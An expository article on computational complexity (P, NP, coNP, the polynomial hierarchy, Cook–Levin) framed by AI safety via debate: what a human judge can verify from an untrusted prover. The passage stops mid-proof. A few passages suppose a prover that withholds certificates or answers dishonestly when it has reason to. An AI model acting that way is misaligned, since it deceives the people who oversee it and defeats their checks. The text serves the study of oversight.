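# P, NP, the polynomial hierarchy and PSPACE, and what they say about what a judge can verify

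## Problems, running time and the idea of a complexity class

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources, mainly time and memory, that a machine needs to solve them. It grew out of an older theory about which problems a machine can solve at all. AI safety researchers use its vocabulary to ask which answers a person can safely accept from a machine when that person could not have produced them.

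*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from what a human supervisor can do. A person can label an image, and a machine can learn the task by copying. Few people could steer a robot through a backflip with unfamiliar controls, but they can see whether the backflip succeeded. On harder tasks, a person may be unable even to judge an answer, because it can hide a flaw too subtle for them to notice. Irving and colleagues compare the first two situations to P and NP, classes that contain, roughly, the problems whose answers are easy to compute and those whose answers are easy to check. For the harder tasks they propose debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. To analyse debate, they replace the human with an algorithm that runs in "polynomial time". This makes it possible to prove theorems, but whether the algorithm fairly represents a person is a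 separate question. Understanding either point requires a definition of a problem and a way to measure the time needed to solve it.

### Decision problems and input length

A *decision problem*, or *language*, is a set of strings of symbols, and the task is to say whether a given string belongs to the set. For example, the question "Is this number prime?" corresponds to the set of all strings that encode prime numbers. Almost any finite object can be encoded as a string, given a convention for writing it down. The number 34 is 100010 in binary, and a network of people can be written as a square table with a 1 wherever two of them dislike each other.

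Restricting a machine to yes-or-no answers loses less than one might expect. In factoring, for example, the desired answer is a list of primes. Suppose a device can only answer whether x has a divisor greater than 1 and no greater than y. A user can find the smallest prime factor of x by starting with y near the middle of the range and halving the range after each answer. For x = 91, a yes at y = 7 and a no at y = 6 show that this factor is 7. If x has n binary digits, the search takes at most n questions. The user then divides out the factor and repeats the search. Since every prime factor is at least 2, x has at most n of them, so the user can find the whole factorisation with at most n^2 questions.

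Running time depends on the size of the input, which is the *length* of the string, written n. A number's value can be enormously larger than its length. A binary numeral of 60 digits fits on one line of print, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* points out, it denotes a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds. Finding a divisor of x by trying 2, 3, 4 and so on may take about x attempts, which is about 2^n. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers takes at most about five times as many divisions as the numbers have decimal digits. Two 400-digit numbers therefore need at most about 2,000 divisions, while trying every possible divisor of either one is hopeless.

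### Worst-case running time

The running time of an algorithm is the number of elementary steps it performs. In *The computational model*, a chapter of Arora and Barak's textbook on complexity (2006), these steps include reading one symbol of the input, writing one symbol on a scratch pad, and stopping with an answer. Inputs of the same length can require very different numbers of steps. For example, trial division finishes at once on an even number but runs to the end of its range on a prime. Theorists therefore use the *worst case*, defining the running time at length n as the largest number of steps the algorithm takes on any input of that length.

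An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if it takes at most a constant times n^c steps, for some fixed number c. It runs in exponential time if the number of steps grows like 2^n, or like 2^(n^c) for some fixed c. The table compares n^3 with 2^n on a machine that performs a billion steps a second.

| Input length n | n^3 steps | Time needed | 2^n steps | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1 microsecond | 1,024 | 1 microsecond |
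| 30 | 27,000 | 27 microseconds | 1.1 × 10^9 | 1 second |
| 50 | 125,000 | 125 microseconds | 1.1 × 10^15 | 13 days |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 1 millisecond | 1.3 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^13 years |

The last figure is nearly three thousand times the age of the universe. A machine a thousand times faster would let the cubic algorithm handle inputs ten times as long in the same time, but the exponential algorithm could handle only ten more symbols. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, compares the gap between polynomial and exponential running time to the gap between writing down a thousand-digit number and counting up to it.

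### Why theorists draw the line at polynomial time

If the line between feasible and infeasible were drawn at, say, n^2 steps, its position would depend on the machine used to count them. Theorists usually define running time on a Turing machine, Alan Turing's abstract computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape one cell at a time. Some tasks are faster with several work tapes than with one. But Arora and Barak show that a machine with a single work tape can imitate T steps of a machine with many in at most 100 × T^2 steps, so an n^3 algorithm turns into one of about 100 × n^6. An ordinary computer can fetch any cell of its memory directly, and a Turing machine needs on the order of T^3 steps to imitate T steps of that. In both cases the exponent changes but a polynomial running time stays polynomial. The Invariance Thesis is the general claim that all "reasonable" models of computation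 can imitate one another with at most a polynomial increase in time and a constant-factor increase in memory. It is a thesis rather than a theorem because nobody has formally defined "reasonable".

A second reason is that chaining polynomial-time algorithms gives another polynomial-time algorithm. Suppose one algorithm takes n^c steps and passes its output to another that takes m^d steps on inputs of length m. The first can write at most n^c symbols, so the second takes at most (n^c)^d = n^(cd) steps, and the total is still polynomial. A programmer can therefore build efficient programs from efficient parts without redoing the analysis each time. However, the number of algorithms in the chain has to be fixed in advance, because a routine that doubles the length of a string, applied n times in a row, produces a string 2^n times as long as the original.

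In 1965, Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds each proposed polynomial time as the criterion for a feasible problem. According to *Computational Complexity* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Cobham argued that how hard a function is to compute is as much a property of the function as whether it can be computed at all. Edmonds had found a polynomial-time algorithm for a matching problem that seemed to require exhaustive search, and he had to explain why the algorithm was worth having. He wrote that, for practical purposes, the difference between polynomial and exponential growth is "often more crucial than the difference between finite and non-finite."

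One objection to drawing the line at polynomial time is that it misclassifies some algorithms. Aaronson compares running times of 1.00000001^n and n^10000. The first is exponential and the second polynomial, but the first is faster until the input reaches about 3 × 10^13 symbols. No theorem rules out problems whose best algorithms look like this. The defence is empirical. Arora and Barak report that when somebody finds a polynomial-time algorithm for a natural problem, the exponent is usually 3 or 5, and that in a few cases where the first algorithm needed something like n^20, somebody soon reduced the exponent. This is good evidence about the problems people have studied so far, but the pattern could fail for the next one.

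Quantum computers are another kind of exception, because they can factor numbers in polynomial time and nobody knows how to do that on a conventional machine. The best known conventional method takes roughly 2^(n^(1/3)) steps. So the distinction between polynomial and longer running times depends to some degree on physics. Aaronson regards this as a merit, because a distinction that is unaffected by the number of tapes a machine has should still be affected by a change as large as quantum mechanics.

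A *complexity class* is the set of all decision problems that a given kind of machine can solve within a given bound on some resource. P is the class of decision problems that a conventional machine can solve in polynomial time. Later sections use two much larger classes, EXP and NEXP, for comparison. EXP contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in time 2^p(n) for some polynomial p. NEXP contains the problems whose yes answers have a certificate (a string offered as proof) that an algorithm can check in time 2^p(n). The certificate may itself be exponentially long.

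### Boolean formulas and quantifiers

Many of the standard problems in the theory concern Boolean formulas, which combine variables that are either true or false by means of "and", "or" and "not". An example is

(x or y) and (not x or not y),

which is true exactly when x and y have different values. Once every variable has a value, working out the formula takes a number of steps polynomial in its length. Finding values that make it true is another matter. A formula with 100 variables has 2^100 possible assignments, and the obvious method is to go through them.

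Quantifiers turn a formula into a claim that is either true or false. "There exists" (∃) asserts that some value of a variable works, and "for all" (∀) asserts that every value does. Their order matters. With the formula above, "for all x there exists y" is true, because we can choose y after seeing x and make it the opposite. "There exists y such that for all x" is false, because no single y differs from both values of x.

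The same quantifiers can range over whole strings. "This number is composite" means that there exists a string, a divisor, that passes a quick test. "This number is prime" means that every candidate divisor fails that test. A single string can therefore prove a "there exists" claim or refute a "for all" claim. The classes between P and PSPACE (the problems solvable in polynomial memory) come from stacking such quantifiers in front of a polynomial-time check.

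### Reductions, completeness and oracles

Theorists have proved interesting lower bounds on the difficulty of very few problems, so they mostly compare problems with each other. A *polynomial-time reduction* from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure f that turns every input x for A into an input f(x) for B, such that x belongs to A if and only if f(x) belongs to B. A fast method for B therefore gives a fast method for A, so B is at least as hard as A, up to polynomial factors.

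For example, a host has n possible guests, and some pairs of them cannot stand each other. The host can invite at least k people without a quarrel exactly when removing at most n − k names from the list would prevent every quarrel. The question of whether enough people can be invited therefore reduces to the question of whether few enough can be removed, by replacing k with n − k.

Other reductions connect problems that look unrelated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through one from Boolean formulas to the same dinner party. The formula has to be a list of clauses joined by "and", each of which offers three options joined by "or", for instance

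(p or q or r) and (not p or q or not r) and (p or not q or not r).

We make one guest for each option in each clause, nine in this case. Guests from the same clause dislike one another, and every guest labelled with a variable dislikes every guest labelled with its negation. A quarrel-free party of three must include one guest from each clause and cannot include both p and "not p", so it gives a consistent choice of values that satisfies every clause. Here the guests p, q and p will do, which corresponds to setting p and q to true. Conversely, any assignment that satisfies the formula makes at least one option in each clause true, and inviting one such guest per clause gives a party without quarrels. Building the guest list takes polynomial time, so a fast method for planning parties would also give a fast method for satisfying formulas of this type.

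A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every problem in the class reduces to it. A short proof shows that the following problem is complete for EXP: given a program M, an input x and a number t in binary, does M accept x within t steps?

- The problem is in EXP, because t is less than 2^n and one can simply run M for t steps.
- Every problem in EXP reduces to it. Such a problem has a program M that finishes within 2^p(n) steps, so the reduction sends x to the triple (M, x, 2^p(n)), and writing 2^p(n) in binary takes only p(n) + 1 digits.

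This proof depends on how t is written. If t were written as a row of t strokes, the input would be as long as the computation itself, and the problem would be in P. A polynomial-time algorithm for a complete problem would give one for every other problem in its class.

An *oracle* is a black box that answers membership questions about a fixed set in one step. The device in the factoring example was an oracle for the set of pairs (x, y) such that x has a divisor greater than 1 and at most y. With this oracle, a polynomial-time algorithm can factor any number. An algorithm with an oracle may ask many questions and choose each one based on earlier answers, whereas a reduction, as defined above, asks only one and uses the answer as its own output. Oracles are right by definition, but the machine in the safety researchers' question is not guaranteed to be. A judge who treated it as an oracle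 would be assuming that its answers are correct, which is what the judge needs to verify.

### Problems and single questions

A complexity class describes how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows over all its inputs, not how hard any single question is. For chess on an n by n board, deciding whether White can force a win from a given position is in EXP, and every known method takes exponential time. Whether White can force a win from the usual starting position on the usual board is a single question with one answer, so either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no" solves it in one step, though nobody knows which. A program can also store the answers to any finite list of questions in a table, so only a problem with infinitely many inputs can fall outside P.

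Hard problems also have easy cases. Anyone can see that 2 is a factor of an even thousand-digit number, however hard factoring turns out to be in the worst case. And a problem in P can include questions that no person could get through in a lifetime, because the definition allows any exponent and any constant factor. A complexity class describes how the running time of a general method grows, so a judge assessing one particular answer has to find out by other means how long it will take to check.

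## P and NP: finding an answer and checking one

If a decision problem S is in P, some polynomial-time algorithm A outputs 1 on every input x in S and 0 on every other input. For example, a program can decide whether a road network is connected by starting in one town, marking every town it can reach, and checking whether any town is left unmarked. Anyone who can run A can decide whether x is in S without help.

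NP contains the problems for which help with a yes answer is easy to check. A problem S is in NP if there are a polynomial p and a polynomial-time algorithm V, called a *verifier*, with two inputs. One input is the question x, of length n, and the other is a string w that somebody offers as proof that x is in S. V must meet two conditions:

- Completeness: if x is in S, then V(x, w) = 1 for at least one string w of length at most p(n).
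- Soundness: if x is not in S, then V(x, w) = 0 for every string w.

A string w that V accepts is a *certificate*, or witness, for x. Goldreich's *P, NP, and NP-Completeness* (2008) describes soundness as the security of the procedure, since no string can make it accept a false claim. Neither condition restricts who finds w or how much work it takes to find.

Take the formula

(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c).

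The assignment a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 satisfies it, where 1 means true and 0 means false. We can check this by looking at each of the three clauses once. The first is true because a is true, the second because c is true, and the third because b is false. A formula with 400 clauses needs only 400 such checks, however many possible assignments it has. SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula of this form, a list of clauses joined by "and", has a satisfying assignment. It is in NP, with the assignment as the certificate.

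NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", a name that comes from an older definition. That definition uses an imaginary machine that may have several permitted moves at each step and accepts an input if at least one sequence of moves leads to acceptance. The two definitions agree because w can record which move to make at each step. Goldreich prefers the definition with certificates, partly because students tend to mistake the imaginary machine for a kind of computer.

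One problem can have very different verifiers. To verify that a number is composite, V can take a nontrivial divisor as w and carry out the division, or it can ignore w and run a polynomial-time primality test. Both verifiers are correct, but nobody knows a fast way to find the divisor that the first one needs. So a judge can be certain that a number is composite even when nobody knows its factors.

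### NP lies between P and EXP

Every problem in P is also in NP. If A decides S in polynomial time, let V(x, w) ignore the proof w and output A(x). This V meets both conditions.

Every problem in NP is in EXP, because an algorithm can try all possible certificates. There are fewer than 2^(p(n)+1) strings of length at most p(n), and V takes at most q(n) steps on each, where q is a polynomial. The search therefore takes fewer than 2^(p(n)+1) × q(n) steps, which is bounded by 2 to a polynomial in n. This gives P ⊆ NP ⊆ EXP. Whether P equals NP is open, though most theorists expect it does not.

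Checking a solution can be harder than finding one, as an artificial example from Goldreich shows. Let 1 be a valid solution for every input x, and let 0 also be valid, but only when x belongs to some set that no algorithm can decide. Finding a solution is trivial, since 1 always works, but no algorithm can check for every x whether 0 is valid. The definition of NP excludes such cases by requiring an efficient verifier.

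### The Cook–Levin theorem

A problem is *NP-complete* if it is complete for NP. One such problem comes almost directly from the definition of NP. Given a verifier V, an input x, and two numbers m and t written as rows of strokes, is there a string w of length m such that V accepts (x, w) within t steps? Writing m and t as strokes keeps the problem in NP. But like the EXP-complete problem in the previous section, this problem is about machines, so we learn little from it about scheduling or logic.

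Stephen Cook in 1971 and Leonid Levin in 1973 showed that SAT is NP-complete as well. *Lecture Notes 3* (Bun, 2023) sketches a proof that turns a run of the verifier into a formula. The proof starts with a problem in NP, its verifier V and an input x. We can take V to be a Turing machine with a single tape of 0s and 1s, and it stops within T steps, where T is polynomial in n. A table with one row per step gives a complete record of the run. Each row contains the machine's internal state, head position and tape contents. The head moves at most one cell per step, so T cells are enough.

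The formula has a variable for every fact that such a table could contain:

- s(t, q) means that the machine is in state q at step t.
- h(t, k) means that the head is on cell k at step t.
- c(t, k) means that cell k holds a 1 at step t.

The clauses then require the table to record a legal, accepting run. Some fix the first row so that the machine is in its start state, the head is at the left end, and the tape begins with x, but they leave the cells reserved for w free. Others require the machine to be in the accepting state in the last row, and prevent it from being in two states or having its head in two places at once.

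The remaining clauses tie each row to the next. Suppose V has the rule "in state q, on reading a 1, write a 0, move right and enter state r". For every step t and cell k, the formula then says that if s(t, q), h(t, k) and c(t, k) are all true, so is s(t+1, r). As a clause, this is

not s(t, q) or not h(t, k) or not c(t, k) or s(t+1, r).

Similar clauses specify the new head position and the new symbol, and others require cells away from the head to keep their contents. Each clause involves only a few variables, because one step of a machine changes only what is near its head. The number of clauses grows roughly as T^3, so a program can write out the whole formula in polynomial time.

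An assignment satisfies the formula exactly when it describes a run in which V accepts x together with some w. So x is in S if and only if the formula is satisfiable. A satisfying assignment also contains w, which can be read from the first row of the table. In *The Cook-Levin theorem*, Balbach (2023) gives a proof detailed enough for a computer to check.

Because SAT is NP-complete, we can prove that other problems in NP are NP-complete by reducing SAT to them. We can first split long clauses into clauses with three options each. For example, (p or q or r or s) becomes (p or q or z) and (not z or r or s), where z is a new variable. The dinner-party construction in the previous section then turns the resulting formula into a question about guests who dislike each other, so planning the party is NP-complete too. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of these problems would show that P =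 NP.

### From a yes to a certificate

Hadzilacos (2025), in *Decision, search, and optimization problems; self reducibility*, points out that in practice people want more than the single bit of a yes-or-no answer. Somebody who learns that a workable timetable exists will want to see it. For SAT, a device that answers only yes or no is enough to find the assignment, because the user can fix the variables one at a time. With the three-clause formula above, it goes like this:

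1. Is the formula satisfiable? Yes.
2. Is it satisfiable with a = 0? This leaves b and (not b or not c). Yes.
3. Is it satisfiable with a = 0 and b = 0? No, so b must be 1, which leaves "not c".
4. Is it satisfiable with a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0? Yes.

The result is a = 0, b = 1, c = 0, which differs from the certificate given earlier but is equally valid. For a formula with n variables, this method takes at most n + 1 questions.

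The Cook–Levin theorem extends this to all of NP. The user turns x into a formula, finds a satisfying assignment and reads off w. So if P = NP, it is easy both to decide whether a certificate exists and to find one. Goldreich reaches the same conclusion more directly. The question "Is this string the beginning of a certificate for x?" is a problem in NP, since the rest of the certificate proves that the answer is yes. The user can therefore use an algorithm for that problem to build the certificate one bit at a time.

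The factoring device in the previous section worked because it determined whether x has a divisor no greater than y. A device that only determined whether x is composite would not, as far as anyone knows, help to find its divisors. In *The Complexity of Decision Versus Search*, Bellare and Goldwasser treat it as a basic question about NP when the ability to decide whether a solution exists is enough to find one. It is enough for SAT and the other NP-complete problems.

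The search also protects the user against some wrong answers. If the device says that an unsatisfiable formula is satisfiable, the user will finish with an assignment that fails a clause, and will know that at least one answer was wrong. But if the device wrongly answers no at the start, the user has no assignment to check.

Goldreich describes an algorithm that extends this use of untrusted help to every possible program. It runs them all on x in parallel, giving program i about 1/(i+1)^2 of the time, and passes each output to the verifier. Nearly all of them produce rubbish, but the algorithm stops only when the verifier accepts an output. If any program finds certificates quickly, this algorithm is slower than that program by at most a constant factor, plus some time for checking. The constant is too large for practical use, at around 2^2000 for a program 1,000 bits long. The guarantee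 also applies only when a certificate exists. Otherwise, the algorithm runs forever unless it includes an exhaustive search that can eventually report failure.

### Why a no is harder to prove

Consider a formula with no satisfying assignment:

(a or b) and (a or not b) and (not a or b) and (not a or not b).

Each of the four possible assignments makes one clause false.

| a | b | Clause that fails |
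|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | a or b |
| 0 | 1 | a or not b |
| 1 | 0 | not a or b |
| 1 | 1 | not a or not b |

The table is a proof that the formula is unsatisfiable, but a table for 100 variables would have 2^100 rows. This particular formula has a shorter proof. Whatever the value of b, the first two clauses can both hold only if a is true, and the last two only if a is false. Many large formulas also have short refutations of this kind. But nobody has found a proof system in which *every* unsatisfiable formula has a refutation of polynomial length, and whether such refutations exist is an open problem (Křetínský 2016, *Complexity Theory*).

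The verifier for SAT works because one satisfying assignment proves that a formula is satisfiable. Swapping its answers does not give a verifier for unsatisfiability, because a failing assignment rules out only itself. The swapped verifier would accept any failing assignment, and satisfiable formulas can have those too. In the first example, a = b = c = 1 violates the last clause, but two other assignments satisfy the whole formula.

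The class *coNP* contains the problems whose no answers have certificates that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. Equivalently, a problem is in coNP if swapping its yes and no answers gives a problem in NP. Deciding whether a formula is unsatisfiable, which is SAT with the answers swapped, is in coNP because a satisfying assignment proves that the answer is no. Swapping the answers to a problem in P gives another problem in P, because an algorithm that always stops with the right answer can print the opposite one. P therefore lies inside both NP and coNP.

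Most theorists believe that NP and coNP are different. If unsatisfiable formulas had short certificates, every problem in coNP would too. To prove that the answer to a problem in NP is no on input x, a prover (a stronger party that the judge does not trust) would convert x into a formula by the Cook–Levin construction and send a certificate that the formula is unsatisfiable. The judge would repeat the conversion and check the certificate.

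This distinction depends on the kind of reduction. *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures*, Cook's paper, stated the original theorem in terms of tautologies, formulas that are true under every assignment, and used reductions with an oracle. A formula is a tautology exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable. An algorithm with an oracle can reverse the answer it gets, so satisfiability and tautology were equally hard under Cook's reductions. With the one-question reductions used here, deciding whether a formula is a tautology is complete for coNP, and it is in NP only if NP = coNP.

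### Problems with certificates for both answers

The class NP ∩ coNP contains the problems for which both yes and no answers have short certificates. The standard example is factoring, posed as a yes-or-no question such as whether 91 has a divisor from 2 to 10. The divisor 7 proves that the answer is yes. If the upper limit is 6 instead, the answer is no, and the certificate is the prime factorisation, 7 × 13. The judge checks that 7 and 13 are prime, that their product is 91, and that both are greater than 6. Since a number has only one prime factorisation, every divisor of 91 greater than 1 is a multiple of 7 or 13, so none is 6 or less.

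An untrusted prover can replace an oracle for a set in NP ∩ coNP. Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm makes many queries to such an oracle. The prover can send a list of the queries, each with its answer and a certificate for that answer. The judge reruns the algorithm, confirms that it makes the listed queries, and checks every certificate. Goldreich uses this method to prove that no problem in NP ∩ coNP can be NP-complete unless NP = coNP, even under reductions that make many queries. The method would fail for a SAT oracle at the first query whose answer is no, because the prover might have no short certificate for that answer.

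Factoring is therefore probably not NP-complete, although nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it on a conventional computer. Richard Ladner proved in 1975 that if P ≠ NP, then NP contains *intermediate* problems, which are neither in P nor NP-complete (Ladner's theorem). He constructed an artificial problem for the proof, and nobody has shown that a natural problem is intermediate, even assuming P ≠ NP. The leading candidates include factoring and graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their points. A long failure to find a fast algorithm for a problem is therefore not good evidence that it is NP-complete.

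### What a judge can conclude from one certificate

Suppose a prover claims that x is in S and sends a string w. If the judge runs V correctly and V accepts, then x is in S. The prover's motives and track record don't matter, because soundness covers every string anyone could send. The judge also doesn't need to know how the prover found w.

A valid certificate proves only the claim that V checks. A list of 40 guests with no quarrels among them proves that the host can invite 40 people. It does not prove that 40 is the maximum, or that the host would enjoy their company, even if one of those is what the judge wanted to know.

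The judge learns much less from rejecting a string w than from accepting it. Rejection shows only that w is not a certificate for x, and x may still have one. For example, if a prover sends a = b = c = 1 for the three-clause formula, the judge rejects the assignment even though the formula is satisfiable.

The prover's silence alone proves nothing about x. There may be no certificate, or the prover may have failed to find one, or found one and withheld it. To conclude that the answer is no, the judge must assume that the prover would have found a certificate if one existed and would have sent it. If both assumptions hold, completeness implies that silence means the answer is no. The judge cannot test either assumption by running V. A judge could test the prover's ability by building formulas around hidden satisfying assignments and asking for solutions, but success would not show that the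 prover can solve harder formulas, or that it will answer honestly when it has a reason not to.

For a problem in NP ∩ coNP, the judge can demand a certificate whether the prover answers yes or no. A certificate for the correct answer always exists, so if the prover produces none, the judge learns that the prover was unable or unwilling to do so, but not which answer is correct.

Many practical claims are true only if one thing exists and another does not. "The largest possible party has 40 guests" means that some list of 40 works and that every list of 41 contains a quarrel. The prover can certify the first part with a guest list, but there may be no short certificate for the second. A rival could refute the second part with a single list of 41 that contains no quarrel. If the rival says nothing, the judge again has to ask whether the rival would have found such a list if one existed, and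 been willing to show it.

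## The polynomial hierarchy: claims, objections and replies in a fixed number of steps

A guest list can prove that a party of 40 is possible, but not that 40 is the maximum. Suppose the verifier reads two strings. Whoever claims that 40 is the maximum sends a list u of 40 guests, and whoever disputes it sends a list v of 41. The verifier accepts if u contains no quarrel and v contains one. The claim is true exactly when some u makes the verifier accept for every v. The *polynomial hierarchy* consists of the problems that fit this pattern with some fixed number of strings.

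### A claim and an objection

A problem S is in the class Σ_2P if there are a polynomial p and a polynomial-time algorithm V such that, for every input x of length n,

x is in S if and only if ∃u ∀v V(x, u, v) = 1,

where u and v range over strings of length at most p(n). The class Π_2P has the same definition with ∀u ∃v in place of ∃u ∀v.

The order of the quantifiers matters, as it did with the single variables in the first section. For example, "for all y there is an x with x = y" is true, but "there is an x such that for all y, x = y" is false. If a claim of the form ∃x ∀y is true, the corresponding claim with ∀y ∃x is also true, but the second can be true when the first is false.

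In the party example the order happens not to matter. A good list of 40 stays good whatever list of 41 somebody produces, so the problem is in both Σ_2P and Π_2P, as Arora and Barak point out. A problem where the order does matter is shortening a formula: given a formula and a number k, is there an equivalent formula of at most k symbols? Take

(x and y) or (x and not y) or (x and z).

This is equivalent to the single variable x. The first two brackets cover every case in which x is true, and all three brackets are false when x is false. In general, someone proposes a short formula u, and a critic looks for an assignment v on which u and the original disagree. If the proposal here were "z", the critic could answer with x = 0 and z = 1, which makes the proposal true and the original false. The problem is in Σ_2P because a program can evaluate both formulas on v in polynomial time.

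Now suppose the critic had to name the assignment first. The claim would be that for every assignment, some short formula agrees with the original on that one assignment. On any assignment, either "x" or "not x" agrees with the original, so the claim is true of every formula with a variable x, as long as k leaves room for "not x". Knowing that the swapped claim is true therefore doesn't help us decide whether the original can be shortened.

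The definition of Σ_2P covers all strings u and v, but a judge may see only one of each. If v refutes u, there may be a better u that nobody proposed, and if v fails, there may be a better v that would have refuted u. The verifier's output on one pair reliably answers the original question only if both sides chose as well as possible. Safety researchers assume this when they treat the rounds of a debate as quantifiers.

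The hierarchy grew out of the problem of shortening formulas. Meyer and Stockmeyer (1972), in *The Equivalence Problem for Regular Expressions with Squaring Requires Exponential Space*, first proved the result in the title, which concerns patterns of text. *Favorite Theorems* (2005), a post on the research blog Computational Complexity, credits the second half of the paper with one of the most important concepts in the field. Fortnow's *Beyond NP* (2005) explains that Meyer and Stockmeyer were trying to classify the formulas that have no shorter equivalent. Neither this problem nor its complement seemed to be in NP, since an equivalent formula can't serve as a certificate for someone who can't check the equivalence. With an oracle for equivalence, however, a shorter equivalent formula would certify that the original is not minimal. That suggested a class above NP, and then another above that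 one.

### Any fixed number of steps

For any fixed k, a problem S is in Σ_kP if there are a polynomial p and a polynomial-time algorithm V such that

x is in S if and only if ∃u_1 ∀u_2 ∃u_3 ... V(x, u_1, ..., u_k) = 1,

with k quantifiers that alternate and strings of length at most p(n). For Π_kP, the alternation starts with ∀. So Σ_1P is NP and Π_1P is coNP. With no quantifiers at all, the definition gives P. The polynomial hierarchy, PH, is the union of Σ_kP over all k.

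Only alternations between ∃ and ∀ count towards a problem's level in the hierarchy, because neighbouring quantifiers of the same kind can be merged. For example, ∃u ∃w is equivalent to one quantifier over the pair (u, w), which is still a string of polynomial length.

Swapping the yes and no answers of a problem in Σ_kP gives a problem in Π_kP, and vice versa. If no u works against every v, then every u has some v that defeats it, so negating the statement swaps ∃ and ∀ throughout and flips V's answer.

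Each level contains everything below it. We can turn a Σ_kP definition into a Σ_(k+1)P definition by adding a quantifier at the end, over a string that V ignores. If we instead add the ignored string at the front with a ∀, we get a Π_(k+1)P definition. The same two steps work for Π_kP, with an ∃ at the front instead of a ∀. Therefore Σ_kP and Π_kP both lie inside Σ_(k+1)P ∩ Π_(k+1)P. All of PH lies inside PSPACE.

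The number of quantifiers can differ between problems, but it must be the same for all inputs to a given problem. A game that lasts n moves on a board of size n does not meet this condition, because no fixed number of quantifiers is enough for every board.

### The same classes with oracles

*The polynomial-time hierarchy* (Stockmeyer, 1976) defines the levels using oracles. In this version, Σ_2P is NP with an NP oracle. It contains the problems whose yes answers have certificates that a polynomial-time algorithm can check while querying a SAT oracle. By the Cook–Levin theorem, a SAT oracle is enough for all of NP. Each higher level is NP with an oracle for a complete problem of the level below.

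The two definitions of Σ_2P agree. Suppose first that S has the quantifier form ∃u ∀v V(x, u, v) = 1. The certificate is u. The algorithm that checks u must determine whether V accepts for every v. This fails exactly when some v gives V(x, u, v) = 0, and whether such a v exists is an NP question. So the algorithm writes that question as a formula, uses the oracle to check whether the formula is satisfiable, and accepts u if it is not.

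Now suppose that S has certificates w that an algorithm W can check with a SAT oracle. We need to replace the oracle with strings that anyone might have sent. The previous section's method for this, a list of the queries with a certificate for each answer, failed for SAT at the no answers. With a second quantifier, an opponent can challenge them:

1. The "there exists" string contains w, an answer a_i to each query W makes, and a satisfying assignment u_i for each formula that the list marks as satisfiable.
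2. The "for all" string contains an assignment v_i for each formula that the list marks as unsatisfiable.
3. V reruns W on w with the listed answers. It accepts if W accepts, every u_i satisfies its formula, and no v_i satisfies its formula.

W's later queries may depend on earlier answers, but w and the answers together determine every query. If x is in S, then a good w with true answers passes, since no v_i can satisfy an unsatisfiable formula. If x is not in S, every string of the first kind fails. If all its answers are true, W rejects. If it contains a false yes, the assignment offered for that formula fails. If it contains a false no, some choice of v_i satisfies that formula, and the check fails. So the condition ∃ ∀ V = 1 holds exactly when x is in S.

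The same argument works at every level, with more quantifiers. Fortnow credits the quantifier form to Stockmeyer and Celia Wrathall, whose papers appeared back to back in the same journal.

### Complete problems at each level

Each level has a complete problem about Boolean formulas. For Σ_kP, the input is a formula whose variables are split into k blocks, and the problem is to decide whether it is true when the blocks are quantified alternately, starting with ∃. For k = 1 this is SAT. The proof of completeness uses the Cook–Levin table of a run of V. If the last quantifier is ∃, it can also supply the table of an accepting run. If it is ∀, the formula instead requires that no table describe a rejecting run.

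Meyer and Stockmeyer did not claim that these problems were natural. They hoped to use reductions from them to prove natural problems complete, as reductions from SAT had done for NP. According to Fortnow, this took until the 1990s, and nearly all the natural complete problems found are at levels two and three.

| Class | Quantifiers | A complete problem |
|---|---|---|
| Σ_1P = NP | ∃ | Does some assignment make this formula true? |
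| Π_1P = coNP | ∀ | Does every assignment make this formula true? |
| Σ_2P | ∃ ∀ | Succinct set cover |
| Π_2P | ∀ ∃ | For every setting of the first block, does some setting of the second make this formula true? |
| Σ_3P | ∃ ∀ ∃ | Is the VC dimension of this family of sets at least k? |

The *VC dimension* of a family of sets, a notion from learning theory, is the size of the largest set X such that every subset of X is the intersection of X with some member of the family. Saying that the dimension is at least k takes three quantifiers: there is a set X of size k such that for every subset of X there is a member of the family whose intersection with X is that subset. Deciding whether this holds is complete for the third level of the hierarchy when the input describes the family by a circuit, since a short circuit can specify exponentially many sets.

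In one version of *succinct set cover*, the input is a formula D, a list of variables x_1, ..., x_n and a number k. The question is whether we can choose at most k of the variables so that every assignment either satisfies D or makes at least one chosen variable false. The choice of variables is the claim, and an objection is an assignment that makes D false and every chosen variable true.

Shortening formulas turned out to be complete as well, but the proof took decades. In 1998, Christopher Umans settled the case of formulas that are an "or" of "and"s. Ten years later, Buchfuhrer (2008), in *The complexity of formula minimization*, extended the result to arbitrary formulas with Umans's help. The reduction starts with succinct set cover and forms

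D or (z and (not x_1 or ... or not x_n)),

where z is a new variable. Setting z to 0 leaves D, so any equivalent formula must include a way of computing D. Setting z to 1 leaves a formula that has to cover the assignments D misses, and the shortest way to cover them is to keep only the variables of a smallest cover. After some repairs to this idea, the length of the shortest equivalent formula shows how many variables the cover needs. But to read the number off, one must first know the length of the shortest formula equivalent to D alone. The reduction therefore asks the minimisation oracle several questions, and Buchfuhrer knew of no way to manage with one. So the problem is complete under reductions with an oracle, a looser standard than the one-question reductions behind the table.

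### How the hierarchy could collapse

Nobody has proved that any level of the hierarchy differs from the next. But if the two classes at some level are equal, all the higher levels are equal to them too.

**Theorem.** If Σ_kP = Π_kP for some k ≥ 1, then PH = Σ_kP.

Take a problem S in Σ_(k+1)P. Its definition has the form

x is in S if and only if ∃u_1 [∀u_2 ∃u_3 ... V(x, u_1, ..., u_(k+1)) = 1].

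The part in brackets is a question about the pair (x, u_1). It has k quantifiers and starts with ∀, so it is in Π_kP. By assumption it is also in Σ_kP, which means that some other formula with k quantifiers, starting ∃w_1 ∀w_2, expresses the same condition. Substituting it gives

∃u_1 ∃w_1 ∀w_2 ...

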